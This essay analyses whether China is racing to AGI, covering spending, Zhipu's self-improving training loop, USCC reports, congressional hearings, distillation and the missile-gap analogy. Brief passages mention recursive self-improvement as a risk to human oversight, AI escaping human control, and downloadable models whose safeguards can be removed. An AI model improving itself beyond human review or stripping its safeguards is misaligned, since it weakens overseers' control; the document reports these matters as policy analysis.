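Transformer argues that a serious state-led attempt at AGI, as Silicon Valley understands it, would require the government to centralise computing power, and finds no concerted move to do so. The Chinese state does plan computing nationally. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes a national computing network and a policy called "East Data, West Computing", under which data centres in western China serve the crowded east. But these projects make computing power available to many users, most of whom would lose chips to a single laboratory under a crash programme.

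Little of the state money labelled "AGI" has gone to anything resembling a crash programme. ChinaTalk gives several examples:

- After the Politburo's sentence of 2023, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to have data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025.
- An earlier national "megaproject" for AI divided about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.
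- Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives, though the details were mostly about uses such as health care, city management and self-driving cars.

The largest sum in the debate is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide over five years. The bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, so much of the money could go to the kind of hardware AGI might need. But the money is meant for the whole industry, including robots, drones and new materials, and state banks usually avoid risky research.

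One argument in the debate ChinaTalk published in April 2025 is now out of date. The sceptic said that American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips and that nobody in China was. In September 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (Z.ai), said that the company was serving its models from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). He complained of tight memory, limited bandwidth between chips, and documentation so poor that his engineers often had to guess.

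Zhipu uses this cluster to answer users' requests rather than to train new models, and Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. The cluster is also part of one company's operations, so it isn't a sign that the state has centralised anything. Still, nobody can now cite a lack of large clusters as evidence that China isn't interested in AGI.

### What the companies want

Chinese founders have been much more direct about AGI than Chinese officials. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further in his 2025 speech on superintelligence. But Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

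Founders have reason to exaggerate their ambitions, since it helps them attract staff and investors. Liang's statement is a little more credible than most because DeepSeek had no outside investors in early 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba promised that year to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous ten. However, it can rent out the hardware whether or not anyone reaches AGI.

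Zhipu's plans are the most specific. Tang announced a "Touch High" plan for AGI research in a letter to employees, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company raised about HK$39.3 billion ($5 billion). 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that about 60 percent would pay for its next GLM model, a system it calls "fully self-training", and computing power. The article says this spending is meant solely to produce AI that improves itself. But the spending it lists includes hardware for training and running models in general, which Zhipu would need anyway.

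The idea behind "fully self-training" is recursive self-improvement, the process on which the dominance doctrine relies, in which each AI helps to build a better one. Zhipu wants each GLM model to learn in an environment that the previous one built. This has three parts:

1. Models generate their own training data, partly by playing against one another, and automatic checks and human spot checks remove bad examples.
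2. AI agents collect real tasks, attempt them, and write programs that check the answers.
3. Models improve the software that trains and runs them.

For the third part, Tang has reported that a model called GLM-5.3-Flash tripled the amount of work the system serving it could handle in two weeks. For example, the model traced a fault that kept the system from moving data and doing other work at the same time, and the repair cut the time lost from over 30 percent to under 1 percent. "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote. People still set the goals, design the feedback and review every risky change.

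This saves computing power that Zhipu can use for research, but it doesn't make the model more intelligent. Tang seems well aware of the difference. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

Chinese officials have also heard about AGI, so if the leadership isn't pursuing it, the reason isn't that they don't know about the idea. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that there was now an "actionable path" to models that evolve by themselves. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that the room was full of major policymakers and investors. Two months earlier, a Tsinghua laboratory held an "AGI-Next" summit, where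 Tang appeared with senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

Zhipu has a goal, a rough technical plan and money that it expects to spend by the end of June 2028, so it is fair to say the company is trying to reach AGI quickly. Several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025, but that doesn't make its goal a national one.

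### Money and training runs

Luong compares the two countries' 2025 spending using estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence and mentions a higher estimate for China from Bank of America. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives an American figure from early 2026.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | At least $350 billion by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google | Under $40 billion by the main cloud companies; up to $98 billion by the higher estimate |
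| Outlook for 2026 | More than $400 billion by the same four (forecast); $650 billion (their later announcements) | No growth from 2025 (forecast) |
| Largest training run in public data, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max |

In 2025 the four American companies outspent the Chinese by almost nine to one on the lower estimate for China, and by between three and four to one on the higher one. The estimates may differ because they count different things. Bloomberg's lower figure is for companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, while Bank of America's higher figure appears to cover the whole country. If so, the higher figure is the better guide to China, but comparing it with four American companies leaves out all other American spending.

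Both estimates show how much each country could put into AGI, not how much it spends on it, because most of these data centres also serve advertising, search and ordinary business customers.

Company spending also excludes government funding. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, estimates that Chinese government-led funding for AI probably exceeds American federal and state funding combined. China's central government alone probably spends slightly less than the American federal government, so the difference comes from other Chinese state sources. Private investment is far larger in the United States.

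The 2026 forecast of no growth in China covers cloud companies, and it would have been badly wrong for Zhipu. Earlier in 2026, Transformer put Zhipu's total funding at around $2 billion. By September, Zhipu had raised HK$75.5 billion (nearly $10 billion) since listing its shares in Hong Kong in January. Investors' enthusiasm varied, since they paid HK$1,588 a share in July and HK$714 in September. $10 billion is still very little compared with American plans for the year, which have grown since the announcements in the table.

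Grok 4's training run used about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max's. Yet VandeHei puts the best Chinese models only about half a year behind the best American ones, while admitting there is no solid way to measure the gap. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to how close a company is to the frontier. A Chinese company could be serious about AGI without attempting a training run of Grok's size.

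### The same test for the United States

The American government doesn't appear to have an AGI programme either. There is no sign that Congress has funded the one the USCC proposed in 2024. The Genesis Mission has deadlines and federal supercomputers, but it is for scientific research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a government AGI programme, begins by observing that private American laboratories believe they are about to build superintelligence. It treats the USCC's recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for more government involvement.

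American companies pass the test far more clearly than Chinese ones. Their executives have named AGI or superintelligence as the goal, several expect it within years, and the companies are spending on a scale that would be hard to justify otherwise. According to Chow, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, but also asked for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

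As far as public sources show, both countries have private laboratories with state support, and neither has a state AGI programme. American officials have offered faster permits, military contracts and export controls that hold back foreign competitors. Luong reports that the Chinese provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, and that Beijing subsidises access to AI models.

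An analyst who treats Zhipu's plans as evidence that China is racing to AGI should also treat OpenAI's plans as evidence that America is. By that standard, a Chinese analyst would find much more evidence of an American race than an American analyst can find of a Chinese one.

### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made the best-known version of this argument in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI was real, but it was between American companies.

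A Chinese plan with a date for human-level AI, or a large budget for building it, would refute their claim about targets and investment. Neither had appeared in public by December 2026, even in the Five-Year Plan, which was an obvious place for it.

Their claim about advisers is harder to check because the article names none of them. The claim would become doubtful if senior advisers began to say that AGI was near, and *Qiushi*'s November article on an "intelligence explosion" is a small step in that direction. Two months earlier, though, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

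Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to economic reforms. A 2024 Party resolution and a 2025 law promised private companies stronger rights, which they took as a sign that the state was loosening its control. This is weak evidence, because freer companies might reach AGI sooner, as American ones may be about to do. Evidence that the state was taking over laboratories or directing their research would count against their reading of the reforms.

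They also point to regulation. Chinese officials have been working on an AI law, and a new Chinese safety association proposed international cooperation in February 2025. The rules have also delayed companies such as Baidu, which showed its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public. But Recorded Future points out that these rules apply to products for the public, so a laboratory can develop a more advanced model without waiting for a licence. Caution about chatbots therefore isn't good evidence of caution about AGI. The argument from regulation would also fail if officials exempted the leading developers from safety rules so that they could move faster.

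China's openness is more persuasive. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish most of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate all others would be unlikely to let them do this. An order to stop publishing would be a warning sign. Free models attract users to the companies' paid services, so their openness is mainly evidence of what the state is willing to allow.

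Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has a simpler explanation of the state's behaviour. He told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now", and that the AI+ plan fits how the Party thought about AI six years earlier. If he is right, officials will pay for AI with foreseeable uses. Heavy spending on a project with no use until it reached human level would be evidence against this.

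In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the stronger claim, that China seeks lasting dominance through superintelligence. An official Chinese text that made this a national aim would be strong evidence against him. VandeHei writes that both countries are certain that whichever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades, but he quotes no Chinese official saying so. Hu Xiaofeng's 2016 warning about intelligent weapons comes closer to such a statement, but he feared China would lose.

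### Other routes to general AI

Recorded Future takes the opposite view, saying that leadership in the race to AGI is "almost certainly perceived in China and the US as critical" to national security. But its introduction to the race relies on Western sources, such as Dario Amodei's 2024 essay and a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also expects the spread of AI to matter more than invention in deciding which country benefits. Chinese leadership documents would count against the claim that China sees leading the race as critical if they ranked AGI below other goals, as the Five-Year Plan seems to do.

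William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET argue more convincingly that Americans may be looking for the wrong kind of programme. Most American companies expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models. Hannas's team has spent years studying Chinese work on other methods, including AI modelled on the brain. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think true AGI needs a body and has to learn by acting in the physical world. A laboratory with that aim wouldn't need 100,000 chips, so observers couldn't infer anything about its ambitions from the lack of a huge training cluster.

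Official Chinese documents allow for more than one approach to AGI. The Five-Year Plan refers to "paths" to general AI, the AI+ policy encourages several lines of research, and some local governments have included brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning in their plans. Hannas is right that the state funds people who want AGI and don't think language models will achieve it.

It is less clear that this amounts to a race. A government in a hurry would concentrate on the most promising method, whereas one that doesn't know which method will work would support many. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that AI has a long history of research programmes that would have produced AGI "if only they worked". The case for a race by another route would look stronger if one of these methods received a large programme with a deadline, and weaker if Zhu's institute and others like it stayed the size of ordinary research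 centres while most of the money went to language models and applications.

### Following closely behind

China could also race by "fast following", which usually means letting Americans do the expensive work and copying the results. The half-year gap between the two countries' models is consistent with this. Recorded Future estimated the gap at three to six months in May 2025, so by these rough measures China has stayed close behind.

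Americans say that Chinese companies manage this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

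Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters reported in November that an American official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Brookings also thinks it is only part of the explanation, because the method has limits and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. If American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models still kept pace, that would be evidence that it had mattered less than the official thought.

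Even if every accusation of distillation is true, it is poor evidence of a race to be first, because a company that learns from a rival's model depends on the rival staying ahead. Distillation is a sensible way to sell good models cheaply, but it would be a strange strategy for a company that believes coming second means losing permanently.

Supporters of the race claim can reply that China might follow until the last moment and then steal what it needs. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Theft could turn a follower into a leader, but China would also need enough chips and engineers to use the stolen model at once, so analysts should expect to see it building up both. If Chinese companies caught up and then worked on cheaper products rather than more capable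 models, that would be evidence against the idea that China was following in order to win.

### Too few chips, or too little interest

China may look restrained only because it can't buy enough chips. Luong leaves open whether its approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Brookings thinks both are involved, since export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. If so, much of the evidence that China isn't racing shows only that the controls are working.

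ChinaTalk's sceptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several huge clusters, but had scattered them among small data centres that were often partly idle. The sceptic argued that China lacked people who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

Later events suggest that the answer differs for the Chinese state and Chinese companies. After the Trump administration agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken every good chip it could get. Officials might reply that depending on a rival's chips is dangerous in a long race, but that would mean they don't expect the race to end soon.

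Zhipu, by contrast, told investors in September that high-quality computing power had become fairly easy to obtain, and that it would buy and rent more. It chose to expand when it had the money and the supply, so its earlier restraint seems to have come from a lack of means. A rich Chinese laboratory that could get plenty of chips and still declined to train larger models would be evidence against this explanation. The tighter American controls of November 2026 make such a case harder to find, because any company that holds back may again be short of chips.

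### Secrecy and changes of mind

China could have a secret programme, as Michael Kuiken suggested when he spoke of its best work being behind a curtain. But the programme would need chips, electricity and researchers, and acquiring them might leave signs. Well-known scientists might stop publishing, or chips might go missing without any company admitting to having them.

Recorded Future compares the uncertainty about Chinese AI with the American fear of a "missile gap", which lasted until satellites provided reliable pictures of Soviet forces in 1961. Data centres are also large enough to photograph, but the pictures don't show what the computers inside are doing. If analysts could account for nearly all of China's advanced chips, few would be left for a hidden cluster. They can't yet, since even the figure of a million chips for 2024 is a rough estimate. A programme that depended more on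 new ideas than on hardware would be easier to hide.

A different worry is that China isn't racing now but could start. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" it will have a clear path to being competitive. Evidence about present policy can't refute this claim about the future. China would have some advantages if it decided to race. VandeHei cites a forecast that China will add almost six times as much electricity generation as the United States over five years.

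Chinese opinions can change quickly. The investor Allen Zhu dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" in 2024, and a year later said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of R1's success. The government's next work report, however, featured AI+ again, along with AI-enabled phones. ChinaTalk suggested that the sign of a real change would be the state or major investors radically centralising resources and changing their tone. By late 2026 the tone had changed slightly, mostly toward concern about the risks, but resources were still dispersed.

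Aschenbrenner's argument would be easier to judge if it included a date for China's awakening. Chinese leaders have now had two years of strong domestic models, and a group of policymakers has heard that self-improving AI is within reach. Each further year without a crash programme makes a sudden awakening somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether "China" is one runner

The debate in ChinaTalk concludes that its own question, whether China is racing to AGI, "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some Chinese founders dream of AGI, officials prefer practical results, and investors hesitate between the two. America has similar divisions, but its private sector has so much money that the companies that believe in AGI can race without waiting for anyone else to agree.

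One reasonable objection is that the Party could order the divided groups to work together. It has much more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, and it used that power in its crackdown on the technology industry a few years ago. If the government made DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba pool their chips and share their unpublished research, it would make sense to speak of China as a single competitor. So far the clearest way it has used this power over AI hardware is to limit Nvidia imports, which made it harder for those companies to get the chips they would need for AGI.

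## What happens to corrections after they are published

A correction is a published argument that a race claim is wrong or unsupported, and it can be wrong too. Garrison Lovely published one on the day the USCC released its 2024 report, in which he found no evidence that China was racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke published another in The Wire China, and Kyle Chan gave a third to Congress in April 2026. Nobody has to answer an argument about what a foreign government wants, so its fate depends on whoever writes next. Later authors usually do one of four things:

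- **Ignore it.** They repeat the old claim, or drop it without explanation.
- **Accept it.** They change what they say about the rival.
- **Turn it into a different race.** They agree that the rival isn't racing to AGI but say that it is racing for something else, such as users or factories.
- **Use it as evidence for the other side.** They quote the correction as an admission, or as proof that a race would be easy to win.

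### The Commission after 2024

The USCC's publications since its AGI recommendation show how its position changed. The table follows the summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) for the 2026 report.

| Document | On AGI | Main proposals or warnings on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report, November 2024 | The United States should race to it | A government AGI programme |
| Annual report, November 2025 | Absent from the nine public key recommendations | A quantum computing programme; tighter chip controls |
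| Staff paper, March 2026 | China's "general AI" is something else | Chip controls miss the AI in Chinese factories |
| Annual report, November 2026 | Absent from the summary | Security checks on Chinese models; conditions on chip exports; a national data policy |

In the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, the commissioners chose ten of their 28 recommendations as the most important. One of the ten is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition", so it could conceivably be about AGI. The other nine don't mention AGI. In their opening letter and introduction, the commissioners don't say what became of the previous year's first recommendation.

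The Commission also asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, partly because a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data. The Commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build such a machine and that it is probably hiding its most advanced work. Michael Kuiken had made a similar argument about Chinese AI when he said its best work was behind a curtain.

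The word "presumes" improves on Jacob Helberg's flat statement in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, because readers can see that the claim is an assumption. But an assumption is also harder to correct, because a critic such as Lovely has no evidence to check.

Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the initiative as a way to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI. But the Commission's proposed steps were all for quantum technology, and its claim about who would control the digital economy mentioned AI only in brackets.

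### "Two Loops" as a change of position

The clearest acceptance of a correction came from the Commission's own staff. In "Two Loops", Luong gives the 2024 report's definition of AGI and then defines China's "general AI". She writes that general AI has developmental goals, such as making factories more productive, and that Chinese developers tailor it to particular industries. A reader who knows the difference can no longer assume that every Chinese plan for general AI is a plan for human-level machines.

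Her title refers to two ways in which wide use could improve Chinese AI. In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish cheap models, developers around the world adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots that use the models produce data that isn't available on the internet, and developers use it to train better models. American chip controls target the first loop and hardly affect the second.

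In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, would "tip the balance of power". Luong describes a different, Chinese approach in which leadership comes "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". If that is how AI leadership works, a crash programme to reach AGI first would be a poor response to China's approach.

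Luong accepts the correction about AGI, but in the same few pages she describes a different race, with stakes as high as those the Commission described. She still describes a contest over the global balance of power, and she warns that the United States could lose "the race to a global user base".

The new claim has better evidence. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of ability and cost a quarter as much. Anyone can check such figures, though they measure popularity and price. Luong says only that factory data "may" add up to a lasting advantage, which is still a forecast.

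A staff paper doesn't commit the commissioners, but her subjects soon appeared in their own work. In August 2026 the Commission published a brief on how China turns data into capital. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) reports that Kuiken, who had first proposed the AGI programme, told Reuters that a national data strategy was now the most important recommendation. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on data and another on China's "Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners want independent security assessments before Chinese open models go into critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. They would also require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales don't take up manufacturing capacity Americans need.

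A short news summary could leave out a recommendation about AGI, so the absence of one is weaker evidence than the proposals the summary lists. But the change of emphasis is clear. Lovely and the other critics may have had no influence on it. The known contents of the brief and the reports don't credit any of them, and there are other explanations. DeepSeek's success made cheap Chinese models a more urgent subject, the Trump administration dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and Helberg left the Commission for the State Department.

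The Commission has also not publicly withdrawn its 2024 recommendation. Supporters of an American AGI programme can still cite it, although the Commission's own researchers write about other subjects.

### The hearing of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan said in the second sentence of his main argument that Chinese policymakers weren't trying to achieve AGI. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it, but said officials and the industry as a whole were more concerned with efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

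Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also testified that day. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, called China a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030, though its "ambitions outstrip its abilities". He put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, while Chan said several months or more. They roughly agreed on how far behind China was, and disagreed mainly about how it had got that close.

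Mahmood thought Chinese AI depended largely on distillation. He argued that the gap between the two countries had stayed so steady that independent innovation could hardly explain it. Chan thought distillation was serious but couldn't account for all of China's progress. Mahmood's argument is weaker than it looks, because a steady gap could also appear if Chinese companies read the same research as American ones, hired people with the same skills and bought chips a few months later.

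His sources also show how an institution's own claim can be presented back to it as evidence. Mahmood quoted the committee's 2025 report to the committee for its finding that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. He then wrote that "independent reporting" had corroborated such claims. His footnote cites two news articles from January 2025. One headline says OpenAI is investigating the matter, and the other attributes the accusation to the White House's AI czar. Reporting an accusation doesn't confirm it, and both articles came out months before the committee's report.

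He had better evidence available. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described similar activity against its own systems. Both companies have an interest in the accusation, but each reported what it had observed itself.

The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by saying that Chinese companies were trying "to keep up in the AI race" by buying what they legally could and stealing the rest, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. His description of Chinese companies following American ones is compatible with Chan's correction, but someone who heard only "the AI race" could easily have thought the two countries were racing toward the same goal.

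Chan's testimony also contains phrases that others could use against his argument. He wrote that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips, the same comparison the USCC had used for AGI. He attributed much of the programme's urgency to American export controls, but a hurried writer could shorten this to "China has a Manhattan Project for AI". He wrote that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage". He meant that this was the wrong way to judge the competition, but a supporter of racing could quote the sentence to argue that America should race because it would win.

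### What the committee published afterwards

At about the time of the hearing, the House Select Committee on China published a report on how Chinese companies obtain chips and models. The committee had probably finished it before Chan spoke. It accused China of seeking control of everything from chipmaking machines to AI applications. As evidence that China aims to catch up, it wrote that "Beijing has been open about what these imports are for" and then quoted Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The committee identified his post correctly but still treated his words as Beijing's. Wei may have described the government's thinking accurately, but his association doesn't set its policy.

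The committee continued to examine theft in June. Some witnesses said that decades of stolen technology had strengthened China, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

In November, after a seven-month investigation, it published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In the foreword, the two chairmen write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. They describe China's goals as market share and lasting dependence on Chinese technology, and they don't say there that China is trying to reach AGI first. This is close to Chan's view, but they don't present it as a change of mind, and they write about the race as confidently as before.

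The chairmen probably used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the administration now does. Translated into Chinese, though, the phrase would make it seem that two congressional committees were announcing a race to superintelligence.

Chan had given the committee much of the material for a different race, over adoption rather than AGI. He had said that Chinese models were popular in American companies and that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. The committees began their investigation that same month and requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. There is no evidence that his testimony prompted the investigation, and Airbnb's chief executive had already talked about Qwen in public. Still, the committees pursued the part of Chan's argument about adoption and did not take up the part about AGI.

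The chairmen's case about adoption has a firmer basis than the Commission's case about AGI had in 2024. They obtained company records and held briefings with the companies, so they could learn what Americans were using. They had less direct evidence of why Chinese companies offered these models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release from the House Select Committee on China, states the intention in its title. The chairmen support the claim with a State Council directive that calls for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The directive is authoritative, but a government can want influence without wanting to trap customers. For the stronger claim, they quote the phrase "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" from researchers at a state academy, whom the foreword doesn't name. Readers need to know who these researchers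 are and whether any official adopted their idea.

The chairmen also try to correct the belief, held by many critics of the race story, that Chinese models are safely six months behind. They cite a Zhipu model that in September 2026 matched the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to attack computer systems. They say Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That delay is close to the six months they reject, but they are right that it offers little safety when anyone can download the later model and remove its safeguards.

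### From AGI to diffusion

The White House still described AI as a race but had already dropped AGI as the finish line. For its officials, winning depended on how widely American technology was adopted. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, and David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. The Action Plan still opened with a race for global dominance. Chan noted approvingly that it described the shortage of strong American open models as a benefit to Chinese companies.

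Analysts outside the government have done the same. Brookings writes that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress". Chan works there and made the same argument in Congress, so the article and his testimony shouldn't count as separate findings. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) writes that the American bet on the most capable models "could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative". Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Americans for fixating on the sources of their present lead and overlooking how China will use its own strengths.

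A critic could say that people who claimed there was an AGI race changed the goal when the evidence for it turned out to be thin. By naming a diffusion race instead, they could keep the same alarm, budgets and rival. The diffusion race also has no end.

The evidence supports the defence that China can compete hard without seeking AGI. The State Council has set targets for the use of AI, and Chinese models have gained users around the world. A country that lost most of the AI market could lose income and influence over standards even if neither side ever built AGI. Someone who makes this argument after abandoning a claim about AGI has learned something, and it would be unfair to hold the earlier mistake against the new argument.

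One way to tell whether people have learned from a correction or only relabelled the race is to check whether their policy proposals change when their description of the race does. The USCC does fairly well by this test, because a Manhattan Project for AGI and security checks on Chinese models in American hospitals address different problems. Chip controls are a harder case. Their supporters have justified them as a way to delay Chinese AGI, to stop China from catching up, and most recently to save scarce manufacturing capacity for Americans. There may be several good reasons for the controls, but their supporters may also have chosen the policy first and found the arguments later.

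"Winning" also becomes vaguer. Chan told Congress that the winner would be whoever best turned AI into "broad-based economic and societal gains". Both countries can do that, and a cure developed in one doesn't harm the other. Market share and control over standards are closer to a real contest. Officials who speak of a diffusion race should say whether they mean broad gains, market share or control over standards.

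The move away from AGI may not last either. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds place recursive self-improvement, which the dominance doctrine relies on, "at the heart" of the American debate over technology controls. Some of the people who argued about users and factories earlier in the year may soon argue about AGI again, but call it recursive self-improvement.

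Through all these changes, people have kept citing China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls it "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing", and Mahmood used the date as well. Critics have pointed out since 2024 that the plan concerns AI in general, but the date is easy to remember and fits any version of the race.

### Chinese corrections

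It is hard to find a Chinese equivalent of Lovely's audit, in which a Chinese author checks a Chinese claim about American plans for AGI and reports that the evidence is missing. Two milder corrections had little visible effect. In December 2025 Li, the security analyst in Beijing, rejected the comparison between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project. Researchers at Fudan University made the same comparison the following month. In September 2026 Xinhua explained that the new American name for AI didn't mean that machines had become superintelligent. Mei Yang later treated the name as a separate category for future dangers. It isn't known whether Mei or the Fudan researchers had seen these corrections, so they may have missed them rather than rejected them.

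Incentives may explain part of the shortage. A Chinese author can safely write that an American programme will disappoint, as Li did. It is riskier to write that Chinese colleagues have exaggerated American hostility, especially when the government also accuses the United States of hostility. Americans who exaggerate Chinese plans face critics who write newsletters, work at rival think tanks and testify at hearings.

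Coverage of the USCC's August brief on data by Guancha, a nationalist news site, is an example of the fourth kind of treatment. The brief, part of the Commission's shift in focus from AGI to diffusion, said that Chinese data policy could give China an advantage in AI. Guancha's article accused the Commission of hype but kept the "could". Its headline, however, said Americans were clamouring that China holds every advantage and that they must do the same. Chinese readers could take this as an admission of defeat from a body that the article calls hawkish.

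The same article helps explain why corrections seldom pass between the two countries through direct conversation. In July 2026 the USCC sent its first delegation to China in seven years, and Kuiken complained that it couldn't get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. He thought Chinese officials saw more risk than benefit in letting technology executives speak to it frankly. The commissioners will therefore rely more on speeches and documents, which are easier to misread than a person they can question.

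### What ended the missile gap

Americans have corrected a false estimate before, about Soviet missiles during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. Khrushchev's boasts and American fears reinforced each other, and President Eisenhower's assurances that there was no gap did little to change the argument.

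In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which had covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, more photographs had led them to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

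The photographs were persuasive because they didn't depend on what anyone in either country had said. The first Soviet missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, which told analysts where to look. Once satellites had photographed enough of the railway network, failing to find more missiles was evidence that there weren't more. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, separately reported that the missile force was small. But the US Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and its intelligence branch dissented from the September estimate and kept a higher figure.

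The correction changed American policy less than one might expect. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly said that nobody had reached a conclusion. Kennedy sped up missile programmes that spring, and the buildup continued after the September estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in the gap had helped to justify contracts, promises to voters and bargains with the armed forces, and these commitments remained after the correction.

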